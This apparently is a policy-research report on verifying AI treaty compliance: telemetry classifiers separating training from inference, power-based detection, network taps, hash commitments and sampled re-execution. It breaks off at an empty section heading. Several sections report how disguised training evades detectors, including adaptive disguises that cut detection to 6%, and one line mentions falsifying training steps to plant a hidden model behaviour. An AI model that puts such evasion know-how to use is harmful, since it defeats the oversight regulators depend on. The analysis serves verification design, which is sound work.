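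The forest correctly classified 98.2% of windows as training or not. Rahman and Tajdari never tested it on windows from a run they had used to build it. Shorter windows of five seconds worked almost as well. A forest built from eight of the nine GPU models classified undisguised work on the ninth with at least 99.4% accuracy. But the examples had to be varied, since forests built from a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

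One reading a second was enough for Rahman and Tajdari's forest, which is a little surprising because a meter that slow cannot properly follow a cycle that lasts about a second. It can catch each cycle at about the same point and miss the changes in between. In their simulations of a meter for a whole data centre, Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second, and detection fell to 33% with only one. The forest probably relies on slower patterns and on readings other than power, such as memory use.

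### Results against disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing classifier, and then rebuilt the classifier with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would work on a new family, they left each one out in turn, built the classifier from the rest, and tested it on the missing family.

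| Disguise | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Any family, with examples of it used to build the classifier | 100% |
| Unseen families that spread training over several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Unseen families, average of all 20 | 92.2% |
| Unseen families designed with access to an earlier classifier | 43–87% |

Detection was below 90% for five of the 20 families. It was only 59% for one of them, even though Rahman and Tajdari designed that family without using the classifier's internal workings.

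The 43% and 87% in the last row are averages for two families after the verifier has rebuilt the classifier with related examples. Before that, the detection rate for these disguises was as low as 6%. Detection therefore depends heavily on whether the operator or the verifier adapted last. An operator who finds a new disguise may complete weeks or months of training before the verifier obtains an example of it.

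Rahman and Tajdari call this round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. Under a treaty it could be normal, because rival governments would probably insist on examining any software that monitored their chips. A government that can examine a classifier can also practise evading it, so the last row may be a better guide than the average to how the classifier would perform under a treaty.

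The results for several GPUs are more encouraging, because training a large model takes more than one chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results partly to the traffic between chips that training requires. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink, the direct connection between Nvidia GPUs, so the forest can only have detected that traffic through its effects on other readings.

Rahman and Tajdari's largest test used eight GPUs in a single machine, far fewer than the 29,000 chips in the earlier example. They expect training across many machines to remain distinctive, since it needs even more communication, but they did not test it. They also did not test AMD, Google or Huawei chips, or disguises that use custom low-level code. Their ordinary workloads did not include inference for many users at once, which is one of the main uses of AI data centres. The false alarm rate in a real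 data centre could therefore be quite different from the rate in their tests.

### Why three flags in four could be wrong

An accuracy of 98.2% does not tell an inspector how far to trust a flag. On 30-second windows, the classifier flagged 98.9% of the training (its recall) and 3.06% of everything else (its false-positive rate). Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are training and that the inspector checks one window from each chip:

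- correct flags: 1,000 × 0.989 = 989
- false flags: 99,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,029

Of the 4,018 flags, 989 are correct, or about one in four. As with alerts from location checks, false flags outnumber correct ones because nearly all the chips are compliant.

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of flags were correct. That share is higher than in the example, even with the same classifier, because training made up more than half of their data and only 1% of the example. If 100 of the 100,000 chips were training, only about one flag in 32 would be correct.

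The forest gives a probability that a window is training, so the inspector could reduce false flags by flagging only the windows with a very high probability. The inspector would then miss more training, probably starting with disguised training.

Continuous monitoring produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds a day. If the inspector treated every flagged window as an alarm, each honest chip would cause about 88 false alarms a day. The inspector therefore has to combine results from different windows before acting.

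### Combining readings over time and across chips

Suppose that the inspector investigates a chip only if the classifier flags it in two separate windows. If the errors in the two windows are independent, the number of false flags falls from 3,029 to about 93:

99,000 × 0.0306 × 0.0306 ≈ 93

The inspector would still catch about 978 of the 1,000 training chips, so roughly nine flags in ten would be correct. A third window would reduce the false flags to about three in total.

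But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a chip often runs the same program for hours. If that program resembles training in one window, it will probably resemble training in the next. In the extreme case, 3.06% of honest chips run programs that the classifier always mistakes for training. The classifier then makes the same 3,029 mistakes in the second window, and one flag in four is still correct however long the inspector watches.

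Gargiulo and Kulp published two classifiers built from their probe recordings, one with examples of disguised training and one without. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested both on new recordings from an H200. The classifier built with disguised examples caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also flagged every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of prompt-reading windows but missed one of the three shared runs completely, and more windows would not have corrected either classifier's error.

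Combining results from many chips also works best when their errors are independent. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 1,000 groups of 100, and the training fills ten groups. With independent errors, a group running other work would produce about three flags and a training group about 99, so the inspector could easily tell them apart. But customers often run one program on a whole group. If the errors affect whole groups, about 30 of the other groups will look just like the ten training groups, and again only one in four flagged groups will be doing the training. The inspector is still somewhat better off, because investigating 40 groups is much easier than investigating 4,018 scattered chips.

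Kimpson and colleagues combine evidence over time more carefully. Their simulated meter measures the power of a whole data centre, and their software looks for the regular cycle of training in five-minute windows. For each window they calculate p, roughly the share of honest windows that look at least as suspicious. They convert each p into a score of 1/(2√p), multiply the scores together, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with a p of 0.25 scores 1 and changes nothing, and one with a p of 0.01 scores 5. Five such windows in a row would give 5^5 = 3,125 and set off the alarm. An honest data centre should have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts.

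In the simulations, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a day, the combined test still caught 87% of 200 such runs, with three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work. In a small real training experiment, the disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to get an equally good model.

The undetected runs are another example of correlated errors. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so even running the test for weeks would not have caught them. The low false-alarm rate also depends on honest windows being independent of one another, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be in a real data centre. Their method detects a regular cycle in power draw, which batches of inference or other repetitive computing can also produce.

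### Does training's extra energy give it away?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will remain a reliable sign of training even if operators learn to disguise everything else. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so it should also use about three times as much energy per token. An operator cannot avoid this difference without giving up the weight updates that make the workload training.

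The argument is sound for a fixed number of tokens, but a power reading does not show how many tokens the chip processed. Each chip in the earlier example can train the 500-billion-parameter model on about 133 tokens a second or run it on 400. It does the same amount of arithmetic either way, so it could draw much the same power. To use the threefold difference, the verifier would need a trustworthy count of tokens, and that count would normally come from the operator.

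Inference often draws less power than training because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory. This difference reflects how busy the arithmetic circuits are, and it largely disappears when the chip is processing long prompts.

Energy is also an imprecise measure of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy used per operation of matrix multiplication on Nvidia A100 chips. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit numbers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers, a factor of about 25. Even among 16-bit calculations, the energy varied by a factor of two, mainly because of the values of the numbers. A verifier who knew both the energy used and the number of tokens could still be unsure how much arithmetic the chip had done per token, and the difference the verifier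 needs to detect is only a factor of three.

Rahman and Tajdari's design relies less on total energy than their argument suggests. The version they propose for use first separates AI from other work, then separates training from inference. The second stage uses the shape and rhythm of the readings. They removed absolute power levels from it, partly because an operator could imitate those levels.

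A large training run uses a lot of electricity, and an operator cannot hide that by rearranging the work. Power meters may therefore help inspectors set an upper bound on how much undeclared computing a site could have done. But a chip's energy use alone cannot show whether it was training a model or serving users.

### Comparing a chip with known work

The classifiers described so far need labelled examples of both training and other work. A verifier can instead record readings from one kind of work and measure how closely new readings resemble them.

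*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) took this approach on a single GPU, using patterns over time in the power readings. Its reference consisted only of training runs for Llama, Meta's family of language models. Training runs for Qwen, Alibaba's family, came out close to the reference. Training runs for ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, were further away, as was inference. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. Llama and Qwen have very similar designs, so the test does not show that training a model with a new design would also come out close to the reference. The verifier would also have to decide how close a workload must be to count as training, and that choice could change how BERT is classified.

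Kimpson instead recorded only the work that an operator had declared. This reference covered an idle H200, prompt reading and text generation with one small model, and the method flagged anything that differed enough from it. Without using any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, even when the training was disguised. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

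The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for almost all of that time and generated text for only about half an hour. The method raised no false alarms during that half hour, but the period was so short that the true rate during text generation could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. On 100,000 chips, that would mean 630,000 false alarms an hour. Finding out whether the method is practical would require much longer recordings.

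An alarm from this monitor means the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Under a declared-use agreement, the verifier may well want to know about such work too. But the operator would have to declare every workload in advance, and the verifier would have to record each one, which would be a burden for a cloud company whose customers change their programs daily. One recording of each workload may not be enough, because when Kimpson made the reference recordings in a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days.

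The reference is also the method's weakest point. A verifier who forgets to record a permitted workload will normally notice the mistake, because the monitor raises constant alarms. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor may later fail to flag training, with no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and then test the monitor with a known training workload.

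### When the operator controls the readings

Chips report their power accurately when nobody interferes. Rahman and Tajdari found that, for ordinary workloads on a desktop computer, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts on a meter at the wall socket. But anyone who controls the computer's software could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari's results all assume that nobody does this.

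The assumption that the readings have not been falsified is fairly safe when a cloud company monitors its customers, since customers do not normally control the software that collects the readings. It is much less safe when a government monitors the cloud company. The government would need either hardware that protects the readings or measurements that do not depend on the company's honesty.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured workloads with a probe that belongs to the verifier and sits outside the chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models they had not used to build it. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69% in the cases they measured. To test the classifier on each disguise, they rebuilt it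 without examples of that disguise. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the fourth disguise raised its detection rate to at least 98%.

These results come from one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the authorities would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. Clamping a probe to each of 29,000 chips would be a large job. A meter for a whole building would be far easier to install, but the evidence for it so far comes from simulations.

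In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements that might work even if the operator had tampered with both the computer and the chip. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. A chip busy with other work has less spare capacity, so it answers late. Different puzzles occupy different parts of the chip. One consists of large matrix multiplications, so it competes with AI models for the same circuits. In tests with language models running alongside the puzzles, larger models generally caused longer delays.

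Another of their tests checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills a large part of it with random data (60 GB in their experiment on an H100), then asks at unpredictable moments for a calculation that uses the data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. In the experiment, this added over 350 milliseconds, which the verifier could easily notice. Running a 72-billion-parameter model forced some of the data out of the chip's memory and caused a visible delay.

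The continuous puzzles use extra electricity and slow down legitimate work. The memory test barely slows that work, but it takes up memory that the operator could use for an AI model. Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for a suspicious delay or measure how often honest operators' chips would exceed one. Their tests also accept answers from any chip of the same model, so a fast answer does not prove that a particular chip is free.

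Monfared and colleagues ran language models only for inference. A late answer could therefore cast doubt on an operator's claim that a chip is idle, but it would not show whether the chip was training a model or answering users' questions.

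## Is the line between training and inference clear enough to write into an agreement?

Telling training from inference helps a verifier only if the agreement treats them differently, as many proposals do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set limits on computation, and all four count the FLOP used in training. Only one has a strict separate limit on further training of a finished model.

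### Why restrict training and allow inference?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The 10^26 run in the earlier example would be 100 times the limit. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, the draft would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP but let operators keep running them under supervision.

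*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a stricter plan, in which the United States and China, and then the rest of the world, would temporarily pause all new training runs. Verifiers would probably check that declared chips were doing only inference.

Allowing inference lets people keep the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues also want to prevent the creation of dangerous models because policing their use would be harder. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and the controls would be more invasive. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting computation instead.

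Large training runs are also easier to recognise, because the chips have to exchange results before each weight update. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two machines with two Nvidia A100s each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Four chips is a very small test, but the paper's rough calculation for a 671-billion-parameter model gave a similar ratio.

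Restricting only training assumes that existing models are safe enough to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models of the time did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then, so the assumption is now harder to defend. The approach also assumes that a model's abilities are largely fixed when training ends, and that permitted inference is not used for forbidden training. Several common activities conflict with one or both of these assumptions.

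### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as a maths problem, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then tries again. Generating and scoring attempts is inference, and it makes up most of reinforcement learning, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*.

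The exact share depends on how the developer trains and what the verifier counts. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP:

2 / (2 + 6) = 25%

If the developer trains on only a tenth of the attempts, generation accounts for about 77%:

2 / (2 + 0.1 × 6) ≈ 77%

Generation takes up a larger share of the chips' time because it runs more slowly. If the chips generated at a fifth of their training speed, they would spend 63% of their time generating even if the developer trained on every attempt.

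An agreement therefore has to state whether generating the attempts counts as training. When the developer uses only a tenth of them, a limit that excluded generation would allow more than four times as much computation as one that included it. The MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and names reinforcement learning as an example. This seems to cover both generating the attempts and updating the weights. But if one site generated the attempts and another updated the weights, the first site's operator could argue that it was not training.

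Public figures are not detailed enough to show how much computation falls into this disputed area. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025, but the estimate does not separate generated attempts from the rest of the research half. That half also includes experiments. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that experiments use a significant share of AI chips and may resemble neither ordinary training nor ordinary inference.

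DeepSeek's models give a rough idea of how much compute reinforcement learning takes. Scher and colleagues list about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3 in 2025, mainly through reinforcement learning. If the R1 figure includes V3's training, the additional compute was about a quarter of the total. Both figures are rounded estimates, so the real share could be much smaller or larger. At 10^24 FLOP, the additional compute would be ten times the draft's limit for further training of an existing model.

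### Synthetic data, distillation and fine-tuning

Synthetic data is training data that a model produces. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can acquire abilities that took far more computation to develop in the teacher.

Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes a trillion tokens. This takes 10^24 FLOP, as much as the MIRI draft allows for an entire training run, but it changes no weights. Training a 50-billion-parameter student on the text takes less than a third as much:

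6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

So inference accounts for about 77% of the computation used to make the student, excluding the teacher's own training. A limit on training FLOP would count only the other 23%.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, so it is clearly training. But fine-tuning the 500-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes only 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example could do it in about four minutes. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether to add up successive small runs on the same model.

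Developers can make fine-tuning even less conspicuous by using LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of the weights and so reduces the traffic between machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that limiting network traffic might not prevent LoRA or reinforcement learning.

### More computation for each answer

A finished model can also give better answers if it does more computation for each one, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Using 10,000 tokens for an answer instead of 100 takes about 100 times as much computation, without changing any weights. A limit on training does not restrict this extra computation, so two operators with the same approved model could have systems of quite different ability.

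Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* examines the shift in computation from pre-training, the long first stage of training, to inference, or running models. Ord argues that the consequences for governance depend on whether the extra inference serves customers or is used for training inside the developer's laboratory. If it serves customers, limits on training are a weaker guide to what people can do with a model. If it is used for training, much of the work of training a new model looks like inference.

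The shift would also help verifiers. Ord expects that rapid growth in the computation used to serve customers would make it somewhat less important to secure a model's weights. A thief who copied the weights would still need many chips to get the best answers from them, and inspectors can count chips.

### An inference-only site that supplies a training site

Suppose an operator truthfully declares that one of its data centres only runs an approved model, the 500-billion-parameter teacher. The model generates the trillion tokens. At about two bytes per token, the text takes up 2 terabytes, a small fraction of what the engineers in the Malaysian case carried in their suitcases. The operator sends the text to a second site, which uses it to train the 50-billion-parameter student.

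| Possible rule | Does the operator break it? |
|---|---|
| The first site may not train models | No |
| No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP | No, because the student's training takes 3 × 10^23 |
| Training and the generation of its data may not exceed 10^24 FLOP together | Yes, because they take 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Operators must report training runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance, with all code and data | Only if the operator fails to report the second site's run properly |

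A verifier could monitor the first site perfectly and find nothing wrong. Its power and network traffic would correctly indicate inference, and re-execution would confirm that the declared model generated the text. Any violation would be at the second site, or would depend on counting the two sites' work together.

To connect the sites, the verifier would need to know what data the second one trained on and where it came from. The MIRI draft would provide much of this information for a declared run. The operator would have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the training data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run. If the first site had handed over commitments to its outputs, the verifier could check whether the training data matched them. But a commitment matches only an exact copy, so the operator would also have to record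 any filtering or editing in between.

If the second site were secret, the first site's records might show only that a large amount of text had gone somewhere other than to ordinary users. That would justify an investigation but not prove a violation, because companies also generate text in bulk to test their models or fill product catalogues. Finding the second site would be a separate task.

Counting generated data as part of training would close the gap in the agreement's wording, but it would cause problems for honest operators. A cloud company may not know that a customer plans to train on a model's answers. A developer that collects text from the web will also collect some that models wrote, with no record of the computation used to generate it. Negotiators could avoid the worst of these problems by counting only data that a developer generates or buys specifically for training.

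### Is a total enough?

The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks verifiers could check the division of computing power between training and inference now or in the near future. This measurement reveals few secrets and can rule out the largest violations. For example, a site that has used only 10^25 FLOP for training has not completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

How useful a total is depends on how the limit compares with the size of the site. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows, in 1% of their 100 days. If the verifier can measure the share of training only to within five percentage points, the uncertainty is five times the limit. The same measurement would be adequate for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a run that large would occupy the whole site for all 100 days.

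Some supporters of training limits do not regard them as permanent. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart used a limit on pre-training because the size of pre-training was sometimes a reasonable proxy for risk. They acknowledged that agreements might later have to cover inference or post-training, which includes fine-tuning and most reinforcement learning.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), argues that neither total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference is sufficient to expose covert development or use. Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, considers rules that rival governments might agree on:

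- Developers keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it.
- Developers report AI systems during and after training, and hand over commitments to the saved versions.
- Operators run only approved systems, even inside the company.
- Nobody uses the systems for banned purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.

A site that did nothing but inference could break the last two rules all day without changing either total.

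This argument is convincing for the rules Cankaya lists. Totals cannot verify those rules because the rules concern particular models and uses. But if an agreement's only rule were a cap on training FLOP, the total would be what the verifier needed. The stronger objection to relying on totals is that the cap itself may fail to limit what models can do, as the student model and the longer chains of reasoning suggest.

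### Rules for particular models and uses

An agreement could instead attach rules to models and their uses. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test whether a new frontier model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to address any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. Such a rule could apply to the student model as well as the teacher, however little computation the student's training took. Testers could also let the model use as much computation per answer as its future users could, so that the results reflect its full abilities.

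These rules require much more detailed evidence, as the following comparison shows.

| Rule | What the verifier would need to see | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training FLOP | The number and speed of the chips, and how long they spent training | Distilled models, and better answers from more inference |
| Cap on the share of computing used for training | Which chips were training and which were not, across the whole site | The same, and large training runs at large sites |
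| Only approved models may run | Commitments to the approved weights, and evidence that sampled outputs came from them | Banned uses of an approved model |
| Certain uses are banned | Samples of what users asked and what the model answered | Harmful requests that look innocent |

Limits on network traffic could help with the first two rules but not with the others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that such limits cannot distinguish inference with one model from inference with another.

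Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, which chips performed it, and when. The operator would keep the underlying data and give the verifier only commitments. Equipment inside the data centre would then examine random samples and release a short result. The verifier would learn little about honest customers, but the operator would have to store or be able to reproduce a record of nearly everything its chips did. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day and thinks it should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

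Negotiators could combine different kinds of rules, using totals to look for very large training runs and reserving the detailed checks for sites with the most capable models. They could also keep the legal definition of training simple, since a computation either changes a model's weights or does not. But they would need separate rules for data that moves between sites and for small runs that add up.

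Even detailed evidence might not settle whether a use is permitted. Cankaya considers secret, banned use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. The weights, software and chips would all be as declared, so the verifier would have to judge the purpose of the text. A drug company and someone planning an attack might use identical wording to ask how a toxin binds to a cell.

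## How can an operator prove that a declared computation took place?

Rules about particular models and uses require evidence about individual computations. The most direct way to get it is re-execution, in which a verifier repeats part of the declared work and compares the result with the operator's record. Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original work, so the verifier repeats a random sample. The operator must not be able to change its records after learning which ones will be checked.

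### Fixing the record in advance

An operator can use a commitment to show later that a record has not been changed. The operator runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash, then gives the verifier the hash and keeps the file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the verifier later asks for the file, they can recalculate the hash to check whether the file is the original.

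The hash of a long file reveals practically nothing about its contents, so the operator gives away no secrets. But an operator can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one. The commitment only prevents the operator from changing the record later, so the verifier still has to check whether the record is true.

### Shavit's scheme for training

In 2023 Shavit combined commitments and re-execution in a plan for checking large training runs:

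1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software pauses the work and saves a hash of the model weights in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the operator could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model processed it, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights at regular intervals).
3. Inspectors collect the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
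4. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the later one.

The last step comes from Proof-of-Learning, a method other researchers devised to let developers prove that they trained a model. The repetition would run on a small cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connections, so the verifier would learn only whether the transcript passed.

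Shavit estimated how much inspection would be needed in a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. That would take roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The plan did not rule out a false transcript that still led to the right weights. A developer could also report one long run as several short ones, passing off the final weights of each as the random starting weights of the next. Shavit suggested requiring developers to generate their starting weights with a known random-number program and to commit to their data and settings before training. But it is unclear whether committing to data in advance can work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data as it learns. Shavit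 also knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging.

Later proposals kept the commitments, random sampling and partial repetition, but changed where the evidence comes from. Baker and colleagues consider devices outside the chips, such as power sensors and network taps, which operators could add to hardware that lacks secure logging. They still list detecting false code and data as an open research problem. Scher and Thiergart would also repeat work in a data centre that both sides trust. Cankaya proposes a system that would cover inference as well as training, and tries to avoid needing chips that both sides trust.

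### Cankaya's design, step by step

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. In Cankaya's 2026 design, taps cover every cable between a group of chips and the outside world. Guards, cameras and sensors make sure there is no other way in or out. For inference, a group could be as small as a few hundred accelerators.

1. **Capture.** A user's request enters, and the model's answer leaves over the same cable. The tap copies all the traffic and calculates hashes of it, without interpreting the contents.
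2. **Commitment.** The tap sends the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the original traffic, with a list of what each part of it is.
3. **Challenge.** At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching traffic into an isolated facility inside its own data centre, together with the model and anything else needed to repeat the work.
4. **Repetition.** The facility contains at least three separate computer systems. The operator trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last. Each confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, then repeats the computation.
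5. **Screening.** Each system checks whether the work obeyed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
6. **Release.** The systems compare their conclusions, and nothing leaves the facility unless they agree. If there is no problem, the answer may be no more than a list of the hashes they checked.

An operator that cannot produce matching traffic fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the computation gives a different result, the operator may have lied, or a stray particle may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how they would investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a cheating operator could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or a verifier could treat every malfunction as a violation.

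### Why both sides might accept it

The operator's weights and customer data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The operator might still worry that the verifier's tap would hide stolen secrets in its signal. A splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the operator an exact copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and compare them. The operator's own equipment also converts the light signal to electricity and back, then sends it on at a different time, which removes anything the tap might have encoded in the timing or colour of the light. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator has not altered the hashes.

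The verifier can rely on its own taps and its own computer in the isolated facility. That computer may need a fast commercial accelerator, which the verifier might not trust. A small, simple computer would then give the accelerator the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so that a rigged accelerator could not simply copy it.

Both sides need to trust only simple components, such as the glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope. Cankaya imposes this restriction because arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

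The arrangement is still riskier for the operator than no inspection, because the verifier's computer would handle the operator's secrets. It could leak one bit of information each time it deliberately disagreed with the other systems. The two sides would need to set a limit on disagreements and investigate if it was exceeded.

### What nobody has built

Taps, splitters and hashing circuits all exist, but the complete system does not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the tap in detail and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The tap has to rewrite each message's technical headers, because an operator could hide information in them. Researchers have done this with a programmable network switch, but nobody has built a version with fixed circuits, which would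 be harder to tamper with and which Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require.

Engineers also have to find cheap ways to stop chips from communicating by radio or through the power lines. Existing shielded rooms can do this, but manufacturers make some of the components in small numbers and test them largely by hand. Cankaya also lists more basic questions, such as how to install the taps securely and what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre.

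Storage looks manageable by comparison. Services that send an answer one token at a time add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. At 12 million tokens per second, the most that the 29,000 chips in the earlier example could process, the packaging would take up about 200 terabytes a day, or ten large hard drives. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing commercial AI services, logs more, about 1 kilobyte per token, but treats the storage needed as negligible, partly because the company can soon delete the logs. At the same speed, the logs would take up about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) a day, and a treaty might require operators to keep them for years.

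### How many records must the verifier repeat?

Suppose that a share f of the operator's records is false, and that the verifier picks k records at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being a true record. The probability that all k are true is (1 − f)^k, so the probability of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments of a training run are false, repeating 300 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one:

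1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

| Share of records that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a hundred thousand, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. The share of records that needs checking therefore falls as data centres grow.

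The verifier must choose the sample after the operator has committed to the records. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training in scientific research, chooses segments with a random number generated only after the commitment, such as one from the next entry in a public blockchain. The formula also assumes that every false record fails when the verifier repeats it. If only half fail, the verifier needs about 600 checks instead of 300.

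A 10^24 FLOP training run would use 1% of the 29,000 chips' time over 100 days. If the operator recorded it as inference, and each record covered the same amount of computing, 300 checks would probably expose it. But sampling is poor at catching rare violations. If an operator falsified one training step out of 100,000, perhaps to teach the model a hidden behaviour, 300 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

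The repetition itself requires little compute. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya considers a daily sample of 3,200 texts, averaging 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. That sample would have a 96% chance of revealing an operator who misreported 0.1% of the work. Repeating the computation for the sample takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than three hours on one chip from the earlier example.

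### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Re-execution is complicated on GPUs because an honest repetition often does not give exactly the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can change between runs. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

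A GPU splits each large sum among many circuits and combines the parts in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip is processing together). In a chat service, the batch size changes constantly as users come and go. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect on numerical summaries of text. Changing the batch size altered the values by up to about 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 in 16-bit arithmetic, while repeating the calculation with the same batch gave identical values.

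These differences are tiny, but they can change which token a language model picks when two are almost equally likely. Because the model chooses one token at a time, based on those before it, that change can alter the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

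An operator can reduce the problem while generating the text. Some developers use software whose results do not depend on the batch size, although an early version ran about 20% slower. *LLM-42* (2026) instead proposes that the server generate text normally, recheck it in batches of a fixed shape, and only then send it to the user. These methods help only if the operator adopts them, so other researchers have looked for ways to check services that don't use them.

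### Verifying inference despite the differences

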